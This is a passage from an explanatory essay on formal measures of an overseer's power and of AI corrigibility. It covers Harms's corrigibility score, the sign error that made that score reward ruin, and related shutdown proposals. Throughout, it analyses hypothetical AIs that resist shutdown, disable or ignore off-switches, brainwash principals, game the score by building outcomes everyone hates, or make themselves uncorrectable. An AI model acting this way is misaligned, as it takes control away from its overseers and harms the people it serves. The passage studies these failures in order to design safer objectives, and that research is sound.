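| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

Having no choice now scores zero, which is a more natural starting point for the scale. Losing 990 of 1,000 options lowers the score by 18% instead of 9%, though that is still a small drop for such a large loss.

The subtraction also stops an AI from earning credit for benefits that nobody chose. If a better cook makes every dish worth 10 points more to everyone, both of Harms's terms rise by 10 and Alice's power stays the same. Her attainable utility and her POWER, on the same scale, would each rise by 10. Excluding such benefits is an advantage when measuring an overseer's control, because an AI shouldn't be able to make up for ignoring her by treating her well. However, Harms later found a serious flaw in the subtracted term.

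POWER can't represent servants who read minds, because in a Markov decision process the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the state and the action, not on what the person wants. Turner's attainable utility can represent such servants, but it counts all the value they provide. Alice attains 80 with them, more than she could with servants who followed her orders perfectly. Non-obstruction therefore allows an AI to take over Alice's decisions as long as it makes them well, whereas Harms's formula gives her no power over any decision the AI has taken over.

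POWER covers the whole state of the world. For simplicity, Harms looks at one domain at a time, so somebody has to choose the domain. If it is Alice's diet, servants who brought her exactly what she ordered but never let her leave the palace would get the same score as servants who also let her out.

Finally, Turner leaves the choice of goals to judgement, whereas Harms's $Q$ comes from a general rule, so nobody can adjust it to make a particular AI score better. But the rule includes any goal that is simple enough, even some that Turner would have left out. For example, it includes "everyone in the kingdom suffers" because the description is short. Servants who refused only the orders that served this goal would therefore give Alice less power than servants who obeyed every order.

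## 2024: from a measure of power to a goal for the AI

Harms needed the power formula for his agenda, Corrigibility as Singular Target, which proposes building AIs whose only goal is to keep their principals able to correct them. *CAST* argues that making corrigibility one goal among several is probably a bad idea because the other goals can give an AI reasons to resist correction. If corrigibility is the only goal, an AI has to be able to pursue it directly, and a score would define exactly what it is pursuing. Researchers can also calculate a score by hand on small problems to see how an AI that maximized it would behave.

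Potham and Harms gave the agenda its current form in 2025, as a research plan for language models. One of their proposed training methods rewards AIs according to a formal measure of corrigibility while they interact with simulated principals, then trains language models on the successful runs. In 2024, however, Harms had thought it would be a grave mistake to make measures like his central to training, partly because nobody could compute them at scale. He preferred to have AIs imitate carefully chosen examples. In October 2025 he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that essentially no empirical work had followed.

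Potham and Harms mean "only goal" strictly. In one of their examples, a principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They classify the refusal as a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than empowering its principal. To prevent abuse, they suggest certifying principals and adding technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Those limits would have to come from outside the AI's goal, which is supposed to contain only corrigibility.

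### Empowerment times similarity

Harms builds the score in three steps. He starts with empowerment, which is how much more power the principal can expect to have under the AI's policy $\pi$ than under the null policy $\pi_0$, in which the AI does nothing:

$$\text{empowerment}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid\pi)}\left[\text{power}(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P(\cdot\mid\pi_0)}\left[\text{power}(x')\right]$$

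In the dinner example, Queen Alice's power is 23.4 with unreliable servants and 42.5 with reliable ones. An AI that retrained the servants would therefore have an empowerment of 19.1.

An AI that maximized empowerment alone might brainwash Alice. Suppose that, besides retraining the servants, it could condition her to care so much about food that she never ordered the wrong dish. Her power would rise to 50, giving an empowerment of 26.6. The conditioning might also change which foods she likes, but that wouldn't lower the empowerment, because her power doesn't depend on her actual tastes.

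Harms's second step is to introduce a factor that penalizes such changes. It compares the probability distribution over the principal's values under the AI's policy with the distribution under the null policy. The factor is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they overlap less. One version he suggests is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose that without the AI, Alice would be 95% likely to prefer pizza and 5% likely to prefer broccoli. If the conditioning made both equally likely, the factor would be about 0.436.

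Corrigibility is the product of the two:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\bigl(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\bigr)$$

Retraining the servants without changing Alice's tastes scores 19.1 × 1 = 19.1. Also conditioning her tastes lowers the score to 26.6 × 0.436 = 11.6, so the AI does not change them.

Harms multiplies the two factors because he saw no obvious way to weigh empowerment against changes in values. In an earlier sketch, he subtracted a flat 200 points for manipulation. But almost any action has some tiny chance of changing somebody's values, so under a strict reading the AI would lose the 200 points whatever it did. With multiplication, a tiny change in values lowers the score by only a tiny fraction.

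Multiplying empowerment by value similarity misranks policies when empowerment is negative. An AI that lowers its principal's power by 10 and leaves her values unchanged scores −10 × 1 = −10. If it also rewrites her values enough to lower similarity to 0.1, it gets a higher score, −10 × 0.1 = −1. An AI that finds the best available policy would choose neither, because the null policy always scores 0. The misranking could still matter in training, where a learner that disempowers its principal and hasn't yet found a helpful policy would score higher if it also rewrote her values.

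Harms also defines a separate score for manipulation, which doesn't have this problem:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi)=\frac{1+\max(0,-\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\bigl(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\bigr)}-1$$

It is 0 for an AI that neither disempowers its principal nor changes her values, 10 for one that only disempowers her, and 109 for one that also rewrites her values. Harms uses "manipulation" very broadly here. He includes handcuffing people, blocking their path and drowning out a conversation with noise, because all of these stop people from shaping the world according to their values.

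Bayesian Investor's *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) summarizes the corrigibility score as empowerment times low impact. "Low impact" slightly overstates the second factor, similarity, which covers only the AI's impact on the principal's values. An AI that cut down a forest the principal had never heard of would score no lower on that factor.

Similarity can also miss large changes in values, because it compares overall probabilities and not each person's values before and after. Suppose a principal is equally likely to hold either of two political views, and the AI's policy is to find out which one she holds and convert her to the other. The two views are still equally likely afterwards, so similarity stays at 1 even though the AI is certain to change her mind.

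### The shutdown problem

Harms tested the score on a problem that researchers at his institute posed in 2015. An AI acts, then its principal acts, then the AI acts again. The principal can press a button that tells the AI to shut down, but the AI can disable the button first.

Simple rewards give the AI a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it earns a point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and 100 points for shutting down if somebody does. It does best by encasing the button in concrete if it expects to make more than 100 paperclips, and by pressing the button itself if it expects to make fewer. The 2015 researchers tried adjusting the rewards to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button. Harms objects that an indifferent AI still has no reason to repair a broken button, and might kill everyone because people could get in its way by other means.

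Harms's own score gives the AI a reason to keep the button working. Suppose the AI ends up either running or off, and the principal values one outcome at 1 and the other at 0. Harms's fixed distribution gives both preferences equal weight. The principal presses the button exactly when she wants the AI off. If the AI obeys, she always gets what she wants, so the first term of the power formula is 1. The subtracted term, where someone with random values decides whether to press, is 1/2, so her power is 1/2.

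If the AI disables the button, both terms are 1/2 and her power is 0. Her power is also 0 if the AI frightens her into pressing the button regardless of what she wants, or if it shuts itself down at the start, because the button then makes no difference. In this small example, obedience gives her the most power possible. This would no longer be true if the AI could also bring about a third outcome worse than the other two, because of a sign error that Harms found the following year.

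The AI would also fix a faulty button. If the button worked only 80% of the time, her power would be 0.4, so repairing it would add 0.1. The AI would explain to her what the button does and encourage her to say what she wants, because anything that strengthens the link between her values and her actions raises the score.

Even if the AI were 99% sure that the principal wanted it off, it would wait for her to press the button. Power is calculated from the fixed distribution, which gives equal weight to her wanting it to keep running, and the AI couldn't do that if it had already shut down. Here the fixed distribution works in her favor, because the AI leaves the decision to her instead of acting on its own prediction.

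The example leaves out the AI's purpose, which is to do useful work until someone tells it to stop. A model of this needs a principal who acts at least twice, first to assign a task and later to call it off, and whose values may change in between.

### What breaks when time is added

Harms extended the model by giving the principal separate values and actions at each of $T$ times. He calculated the corrigibility score at each time and took the average:

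$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\text{empowerment}_t(\pi)\times\text{sim}\bigl(P(V_t\mid\pi),\,P(V_t\mid\pi_0)\bigr)$$

The principal at each time can care about the whole of history, including what happens long after she has spoken. Harms found three problems with this.

An early command can bind the AI forever. Suppose the principal orders it on Monday to turn everything it can into paperclips, then changes her mind on Tuesday. Her power on Monday depends on whether the world eventually becomes what she asked for that day. Monday counts as much in the average as any later day, so later commands can't remove its share of the score. Harms wasn't sure this was entirely bad, because it would also stop a principal who developed a brain tumor from undoing an earlier command to make the world good.

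The AI may also refuse to shut down. Suppose obeying a shutdown command today adds 0.5 to today's score, but staying available would add 0.5 on each of the next nine days. By refusing, the AI loses 0.5 and preserves 4.5. It would still refuse if the overseer told it she would never need it again, because the score is calculated by drawing her future values at random from the fixed distribution, whatever the evidence. For the same reason, the AI might refuse to spend resources that she could want under some future values.

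The third problem comes from comparing the principal's values with what they would have been under the null policy. If an AI did nothing for long enough, its principal would probably scrap it and build another, which might gradually change her values. The real AI would then get a higher similarity score by making the changes it expects the replacement would have made, so it might brainwash her.

Harms proposes to fix this by making the AI care mainly about the present. A real machine has to work out the time from clocks and memories, but the average treats the AI as if it knew exactly where it was in the sequence and could follow a different rule at each time. Harms therefore requires the AI to use the same rule whenever it can't tell two times apart, and weights each time's score by the probability the AI gives to that time being the present. As the AI becomes more certain what time it is,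 almost all the weight falls on the present.

With that weighting, Monday's paperclip order would count for very little on Tuesday, and the AI would give up little by obeying a command to shut down. To reduce the brainwashing problem, Harms also suggested changing the null policy so that the imagined case of the AI doing nothing covers only the present moment. He thought that some weight on nearby times, or a penalty for manipulating past and future versions of the principal, might also help, but he described these ideas as a starting point and didn't work out the details.

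A reader posting as Towards_Keeperhood worried that an AI that cared only about today would have a reason to modify itself so that tomorrow's version kept serving today's principal. Harms expected a corrigible AI to point out the issue to its principal instead. But he conceded that the mathematics guarantees this only in some cases, because the AI interprets an order by considering who else would have given it. For example, if almost everyone who would say "make paperclips" cared only about paperclips, the AI would have a reason to make itself permanently devoted to them.

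Towards_Keeperhood also asked whether the score could handle the original case, in which an AI is partway through a task when its principal tells it to stop. The AI might prevent her from giving the second command so that it can finish the first. Harms started on a long mathematical reply, and he discovered the sign error while working on a toy problem for this reader.

### Teaching and outside manipulators

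The similarity factor can't distinguish brainwashing from learning. If a principal asks an AI about the history of philosophy and changes her mind about something as a result, similarity falls just as it would if the AI had tricked her. Harms pointed this out himself but had no better formula. He added that the AI might even brainwash her into unlearning what it had taught her.

Wei Dai noticed that the factor also discourages an AI from protecting its principal against other manipulators. Suppose a cult would convert her under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. If the AI kept the cult away, her values would differ from what they would have been under that policy, so the AI would lose points, even if she had asked it to protect her.

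Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The AI couldn't even give her general-purpose tools, such as a fortress, if she might use them to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on the cult's behalf.

He hoped that comparing only the present moment would help. Suppose that in each minute the AI has a one in $10^{30}$ chance of freezing until the minute is over. The null policy is then to freeze for that one minute, which would hardly affect the principal's values. An AI judged against this baseline could build her a fortress on request, even though over the years her values would end up very different from those of someone with no protection.

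But a one-minute baseline is also easier to evade. An AI could shift her opinions slightly every minute, and each comparison would start from the opinions it had already shifted. Turner's updating baseline had the same weakness in the case of the robot and the vase.

Wei Dai complained more broadly that Harms's earlier essays had made him too optimistic about corrigibility. Part of its appeal is that it might let people build safe AI without first understanding human values. If corrigibility depends on not manipulating those values, and nobody can define manipulation, the difficulty remains. Harms apologized for the impression and admitted that, under his formula, an AI would have to learn roughly what people value before it could tell which actions would interfere with those values. He still saw an advantage over loading values into an AI, because the designers wouldn't have to supply that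 understanding in advance.

That seems right, but it doesn't explain how anyone would check the AI's understanding. When Wei Dai asked how to collect training examples without a definition, Harms suggested starting with a few familiar tasks, listing as fully as possible what manipulation would look like in them, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers could then gradually relax the restrictions.

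Seth Herd thought the AI could let the principal decide. If she currently wants to be well informed but protected from manipulation, an AI that does what she wants will aim for the balance she prefers. Harms replied with an example. On Monday he wants to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified, whereas Herd's AI might act on his wish to want to exercise. Herd answered that a person in this position is confused about what he wants, so the AI should ask him. Harms objected that the AI might be confident about what he really wants, and then it would have no need to ask.

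Another reader suggested limiting the AI to the amount of influence that is normal for each instruction. "Teach me about philosophy" would permit about as much influence as ordinary teaching has, and the AI would avoid unusually persuasive methods. Harms found this promising but imagined a propagandist who pays AIs to brainwash their principals. An AI might use its permitted influence to carry out a deal with him. The reader agreed that both the kind and the amount of influence have to be typical of the task, and added that some such deals might be welcome, such as an insurer's offer to pay someone to stop smoking.

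### Securing shutdown without measuring power

Two proposals from 2025 try to make AIs accept shutdown without measuring the principal's power. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on safety. Nayebi proves that the AI always waits for approval in a one-round game, which is unsurprising because the top objective rewards waiting. A second theorem bounds the chance of failure over many rounds when the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly. Its conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so it covers only AIs that care very little about later rounds.

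*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a way to modify an existing goal so that an AI has no incentive to resist changes to it. The AI can reject any update, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for an action is the long-run value it would expect if it rejected updates, whether or not it actually does, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch reduces the reward by 1, and the bonus is 0.1. Doing the task and accepting updates earns 10.1, while unplugging the switch first earns at most 9.1, so the AI leaves the switch alone and obeys it. In one of Hudson's small grid worlds, an agent could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a target. Agents trained with the transformed reward usually disabled only the illegitimate ones. Agents trained in four other ways almost never did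 this.

Both proposals avoid choosing a distribution over the principal's possible values, but they also require less of the AI. Hudson leaves it to the original goal to give the agent a reason to tell its principal that something has gone wrong. Nayebi's agent must not lie, but its safety objectives don't reward it for volunteering information. An AI that maximized Harms's score would have a reason to inform its principal, because a principal who doesn't know that something is wrong can't use her power to correct it.

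## 2025: the sign error that made the formula reward ruin

Late in 2025, Harms announced that an AI maximizing his score would try to ruin the world. He still thought corrigibility was a good goal for an AI, but his formula for power contained a mistake. The formula subtracts how well things would turn out for a person if somebody else's values guided her action, so that someone whose choices make no difference scores zero. But an AI can also raise the score by making the world terrible, which lowers the subtracted term.

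### How ruin gets the highest score

To show the problem, Harms makes two simplifying assumptions. A person's order reveals her values perfectly, and the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. The AI's behavior is then a function $f$ with two inputs, the values it observes in her directly and the values her order expresses. Her power becomes

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q}\bigl[v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\bigr]$$

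In the first term, the AI observes values $v'$ but receives an order that expresses $v$. The two are drawn independently, so they usually disagree. In the subtracted term, both inputs are $v'$, so they always agree. An AI that checks whether the order fits the person's values can therefore get a high score by behaving well when they disagree and badly when they agree.

Suppose a principal tells an AI what to build on an empty plot. Three value functions are equally likely, one each for a person who wants a park, a library or a pool. Each function assigns 1 to that person's favorite, 0 to the other two projects and −1 to a garbage dump.

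An obedient AI builds whatever the principal orders, so the first term is 1. In the subtracted term, the order comes from someone with random values and matches the principal's favorite a third of the time, so that term is 1/3. The obedient AI scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

A second AI, the dump AI, obeys when the order and the observed values disagree, and builds the dump when they agree. They agree a third of the time in the first term, so that term falls to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In the subtracted term they always agree, so everyone always gets the dump and the term is −1. The dump AI scores 1/3 − (−1) = 4/3, twice as much as the obedient one. Real people usually order what they want, so in practice the dump AI would almost always build the dump.

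No other policy scores higher. In six of the nine combinations of observed values and orders, the two disagree. The result then counts only in the first term, and only the person who gave the order judges it, so the AI should obey. In the other three, the result counts in both terms. If a park lover orders a park, the first term includes her opinion of the result, and the subtracted term includes her opinion and those of the library lover and the pool lover. Her opinion cancels, leaving the other two subtracted. The AI therefore does best by building whatever the library lover and the pool lover hate most.

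This works even if the dump is only slightly worse than the other options, and the AI's score rises as the dump gets worse. If everyone valued the dump at −10, the dump AI would score about 7.3. Harms concluded that a maximizer would make itself impossible to correct and then turn as much of the universe as it could into whatever is worst by typical values, which might include torturing people.

The same thing happens at Queen Alice's dinner if the kitchen can also serve gruel, which everyone values at −100. Servants who reliably follow orders give the queen a power of 42.5. Now suppose they read her favorite food from her body language, serve gruel whenever she orders that food, and otherwise bring what she ordered. Her power doubles to 85, even though she eats gruel nine nights out of ten and gets a dish she ordered by mistake on the tenth.

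The similarity factor in Harms's corrigibility score doesn't prevent this, because the servants never change what she wants. His solution to the shutdown problem fails too. If the AI can bring about a third outcome that is worth −1 to everyone, it can raise the principal's power from 1/2 to 1 by producing that outcome whenever her choice to press the button or leave it alone matches her wishes.

### How the error survived

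Harms had come close to the problem in 2024, when he noticed that an AI could raise his measure by ensuring that a world suited to one set of values was as bad as possible for people with other values. He found this somewhat worrying but wasn't sure how much it mattered, and he left it for later.

He had two reasons to expect obedience to win anyway. One was that in the subtracted term the AI has no information about the values $v$ used to judge the result, so it seemed unable to do much harm by those values in particular. But nearly everyone dislikes a garbage dump, so the AI can do harm by making one without knowing whose values apply. The other was that departing from people's orders would risk lowering the first term. But that risk is tiny when there are many possible values, because the order and the observed values then hardly ever agree. With a thousand equally likely value functions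 instead of three, the dump AI's first term is 0.998, compared with 1 for the obedient AI.

The dump AI scores higher only by comparing the principal's values with her order. This disproves Harms's claim, which he had also argued for, that an AI maximizing his score would do equally well if it couldn't see her values.

His examples didn't reveal the mistake because none of them included an outcome everybody hated. Adding one to any of them would have exposed it. Without the dump, obedience is the best policy for the empty plot. Every remaining option is somebody's favorite, so giving a park lover a library would please the library lovers and raise the subtracted term.

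None of the researchers who read the work seemed to notice the error, and as far as Harms knew, nobody else at his institute had examined the formula seriously. The error lasted for more than a year, until he worked through the toy problem for Towards_Keeperhood. One reader suggested turning the episode into an exercise, in which people with ambitious theories would present a formula they know to be broken, explain why it once seemed promising, and ask readers to find the flaw before looking at the answer. That seems worthwhile, since this flaw is easy to miss in the original notation but takes only a few lines of arithmetic to confirm.

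### Attempts at a repair

The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term. The obedient AI then scores 1 and the dump AI scores 1/3.

Harms worries about what the AI would do under this version when an order is unclear. Suppose the principal mumbles, so that any guess about what she wants built is worth 1/3 on average. If acquiring more money and land would be worth 0.5 to people whatever their values, the AI would do that instead. Whenever it couldn't tell what the principal had asked for, it would serve typical or simple values, many of which might favor gathering power. The AI would still have a reason to help her express herself, because obeying a clear order is worth 1, but it might gather a lot of power before she made herself clear.

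To avoid this, Towards_Keeperhood suggested that the values in the formula could stand for fairly short-term goals that a principal might want fulfilled. The AI could learn from evidence how likely people are to have each goal, and this learned distribution would replace Harms's simplicity-weighted $Q$. Few people who mumble about a building want their AI to acquire land, so the AI would have less reason to do it.

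A learned distribution would probably make the AI more sensible in ordinary cases but weaken the protection for unusual wishes. Suppose the AI learns that its principal is 99% likely to want it switched off, and that her orders get through 98% of the time. Waiting for an order scores 0.98, while shutting down unasked scores 0.99, so the AI would act on its own prediction. If both wishes had equal weight, shutting down unasked would score only 0.5. Developers would also have to fix the distribution before the AI started work, as Harms did with $Q$, so that the AI couldn't raise its score by changing what people want.

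Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, $v^*$, independently of the others:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(f(v',v))\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[v(f(v^*,v'))\right]$$

The order and the observed values are now unrelated in both terms, so the AI gains nothing by comparing them. The obedient AI still scores 2/3. For the dump AI, the order and the observed values now agree only a third of the time, so its subtracted term rises from −1 to −1/9 and its score falls to 4/9.

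Harms wasn't satisfied, because the formula had become even more complicated, no longer seemed to express what power means, and still contained the minus sign. The independence is also artificial, because a real AI will meet people whose orders reflect the values it observes. Its developers would have to teach it to ignore those values.

The minus sign can still do harm in this version. Suppose the AI could build a very loud park, library or pool, which its fans value at 0.9 and everyone else at −1. An AI that always built the loud version of what people ordered would have a first term of 0.9 and a subtracted term of about −0.37, for a score of 1.27. It would outscore the obedient AI even though it learned about people's values only through their orders. Harms noticed this problem in 2024, and the third draw doesn't fix it.

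Another reader proposed two further repairs. One is to subtract only half of the second term. The two AIs then tie, and the dump AI wins as soon as there are four equally likely value functions instead of three:

| Version of the formula | Obedient AI | Dump AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| No subtracted term | 1 | 0.33 |
| Third draw of values | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Half the subtracted term | 0.83 | 0.83 |
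| Half the subtracted term, four value functions | 0.88 | 1 |

The reader also suggests setting a minimum for the subtracted term, equal to what people would get if the principal took no action. If an empty plot is worth 0 to everyone, the dump AI's score drops to 1/3 and the obedient AI again scores higher. But the AI also controls what happens when the principal does nothing, and if it builds the dump then too, its score returns to 4/3. The minimum has to be something the AI can't lower, such as what people would have if the AI didn't exist.

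Harms abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. His main lesson was that nobody should trust his mathematics, and he added that people who want to believe something is safe can miss even obvious errors. He also considered the episode very weak evidence that a sign error in a real system could cause enormous suffering.

Discarding it seems right even if the score is only used to measure an overseer's control and never to train an AI. An auditor who computed the overseer's power alongside the dump AI would get 4/3 and conclude that the overseer was very powerful. Reporting the two terms separately would at least show that the high score came from a terrible baseline.

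### Which minus signs are safe

POWER also has a minus sign, but it doesn't cause this problem. Turner and colleagues subtract only the present reward, which the optimal value already includes. This leaves an average of future rewards, all counted positively, so making the future worse can never raise the score. They prove that POWER can't exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward available in any state. An agent reaches that limit if it can get to every state in one step and stay there. By contrast, the dump AI gives its principal a power of 4/3, although nobody values any outcome at more than 1.

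Harms's definition of empowerment also subtracts the principal's power under the null policy. That is harmless in this respect, because the AI can't change what would have happened if it had done nothing. Harms's rule is to be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for a person's values, but the danger seems to arise specifically when the AI's behavior can affect the quantity being subtracted.

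POWER is an average with nothing subtracted, so its zero does not mark a lack of choice. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2 if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and 0.9 if they are uniform between 0.8 and 1, although the agent has no choice in either case. This matters little to Turner and colleagues, who treat power-seeking as relative and only compare one action with another. It matters more for an overseer, because her POWER can be high in a pleasant world even if she has no control.

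Suppose a clumsy but obedient AI builds what the principal ordered 80% of the time and one of the other two favorites the rest of the time. Another AI ignores her and always builds a garden that everyone values at 0.9. With nothing subtracted, the clumsy AI scores 0.8 and the AI that ignores her scores 0.9. Harms's original formula gives 0.47 and 0, which describes the principal's control much better.

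One can also get a zero without subtracting anyone's values. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice, and requires a measure of power to reflect "steering, not luck". Oberman argues that POWER fails this test because it also depends on how good the reachable outcomes are. Oberman instead measures the AI's power by how far its messages could shift a person's behavior and circumstances from what they would be without the AI. This power is zero if the person never follows the advice, and if the person follows it 30% of the time, the AI can shift the probability of any result of a single step by at most 0.3.

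This distance is a suitable measure of power for an AI that might be dangerous, because the ability to wreck things should count as power. It would be a poor measure of the principal's power, since a world that reliably did the opposite of what she asked would be as far from the default as one that obeyed her. Oberman therefore measures her power as the value she can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the AI tells her. Her loss is what she could have attained at the outset without the AI, minus what she can expect now. The AI can't change the first quantity, so it can reduce her measured loss only by leaving her better off.

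### Teaching by example

Harms preferred training on chosen examples to training on his formula even before he found the error. He trusted people to recognize subtle failures of corrigibility in concrete situations more than he trusted himself to write an equation that would rule them out. He hoped that an AI imitating good examples would pick up the general idea without anyone stating it exactly.

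Examples avoid the sign error but leave the definition implicit. Wei Dai pointed out that a dataset might mix several ideas of what counts as manipulation, and whether the AI generalized from them sensibly would then be a matter of luck. Harms has also become less hopeful that developers could correct an imperfect AI step by step, because a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the AI, and the visible signs of a flaw might disappear before the flaw does.

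Harms doesn't seem to have published a replacement formula. In 2026 he began running a fund for corrigibility research. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) invites both formal models and training experiments, but warns that very esoteric theory is unlikely to win support. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), Harms writes that formalism has a limited role in building today's kind of AI but is extremely valuable for testing intuitions. Almost none of the more than 100 applications he received proposed work on the mathematics. One reviewer who admired his agenda said it was unclear why a formalism would matter under current methods. The sign error suggests one reason it might, since Harms thought his score rewarded obedience and learned otherwise only because he had written it down precisely enough to check.

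He describes the first eight grants in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026). Two of them will test his advice about examples. Ian Kahn received $35,000 to build a benchmark of corrigible behavior and to train openly available language models with corrigibility as their only goal. The benchmark will include simulated tasks, which another language model will grade using human-written criteria. Ben Saudek received $3,000 for a smaller training experiment, with a dataset meant to distinguish corrigibility from similar ideas, to see how far what a model learns carries over to new situations.

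A third grant, of $20,000, went to Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu for a new attempt at a formal definition. They plan to base it on observable evidence of what the principal wants, such as the instructions developers give an AI and records of people correcting it. They also hope to prove that an AI that meets their definition will shut down when told to, and to check the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Harms is unsure that they will succeed. Lean can't determine whether a definition captures what people mean by corrigibility, but it would have rejected any proof that obeying is the best policy under Harms's formula.

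## 2025 and 2026: counting the goals a fallible person can reach

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power adds up how well a person could do at each goal she might have. It has no subtracted term that an AI could lower to raise the score, so making her worse at any goal always reduces her total. On the empty plot, a park lover who orders a park and gets a garbage dump scores 0 for that goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* introduced the measure, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* later derived most of it from axioms. Both papers also combine many people's scores over time, but an overseer's control depends first on one person's score.

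### One goal at a time

A goal here is a set of states. A person attains it by reaching any state in the set, and she can't partly attain it. For example, the goal "be indoors at nightfall" contains every state in which it is nightfall and she is indoors.

Heitzig and Potham don't have the AI work out which goal the person has, because people's goals change and observers often can't identify them. The AI instead needs a human policy function that reflects her habits and mistakes. In this model she can adapt to what the AI has already done, unlike Harris and Suo's Agent H, but she can't see what it plans to do next.

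Her goal-attainment capability for a goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The expectation depends on how she acts when she has this goal, on the AI's policy, and on what other people do, averaged over their possible goals.

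Suppose she wants to reach a library two steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. At the first junction she takes the correct corridor 80% of the time and otherwise ends up somewhere she can't leave. From the corridor she always reaches the library on the next step. The library scores 1, the corridor scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the junction scores 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.648, which is her 80% chance of arriving, discounted over two steps.

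The calculation stops when the person reaches the goal, so visiting the library for a moment counts as much as spending the afternoon there. POWER would keep adding rewards at every step. To include a goal like "stay healthy for ten years", the modeller has to use states that record the person's past health.

This formula rests on fairly mild axioms. Capability depends only on the probabilities of what will happen. It is 0 exactly when she has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 only once she has reached it. It rises whenever her prospects at the next step improve. If two situations might lead to the same next state with the same probability, the value of that state doesn't affect which situation scores higher. These conditions leave some freedom in how values between 0 and 1 are scaled. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest version, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

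### From one goal to many

Individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on a list:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If she can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain, each contributes 1 to the sum and her power is $\log_2 k$. Two such goals give her 1 bit and eight give her 3 bits.

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) makes the measure favor reliable control over chancy control. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes. Another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of outcomes, so she can get any one of four outcomes with probability 1/2. With $\zeta = 1$, both sums are 2 and both people have 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the first sum is still 2, but the second is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the second person has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham assume as an axiom that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable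 one increases power, which requires $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

That axiom has an awkward consequence for an overseer. Suppose an AI does what she wants 70% of the time, whether she wants it to keep running or to stop. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A second AI always keeps running when she wants it to, but stops only 20% of the time when she wants it to. Its sum is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, so by this measure the second AI gives her more power, even though she can rarely stop it. A plain average of the two capabilities would be higher for the first AI, at 0.7 compared with 0.6.

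The measure uses a logarithm so that power adds up across independent situations. If she can choose any of four meals and, separately, any of eight books, she has 32 combinations. Her power is 2 bits over meals, 3 bits over books, and 5 bits over both.

Under the remaining axioms, the labels on goals don't matter, and improving a person's chances at any goal raises her power. A goal she can attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. Adding a goal she has no chance of reaching changes nothing, and delaying everything equally doesn't change the ranking. Together with the preference for reliability, these axioms require a formula that sums her capabilities, each raised to the same exponent above 1.

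Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta = 2$, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With eight possible outcomes, a person who can choose any of them has 3 bits. A person who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0, and one who gets a random outcome whatever she does has −3. But here they count only final outcomes as goals, setting aside their general rule that every state must belong to at least one goal. Under that rule, a person has always attained at least one goal already, so her power can't be negative.

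### How many options to offer

The menu example shows what difference human error makes. An AI decides how many options to offer a person, and each option leads to a different final outcome. Whatever she wants, she is $e^\beta$ times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, where $\beta$ (beta) measures her rationality. With $\beta = 3$, that is about 20 times as likely. Her capability for each of the $k$ outcomes on the menu is

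$$C=\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+k-1}$$

The table uses $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. The last two columns give her average payoff if each option's payoff is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first of these assumes she always picks the best option, as POWER does. The second assumes she picks the best option as often as the model predicts and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

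| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Individual power in bits | Average payoff without mistakes | Average payoff with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 77% | 2.05 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

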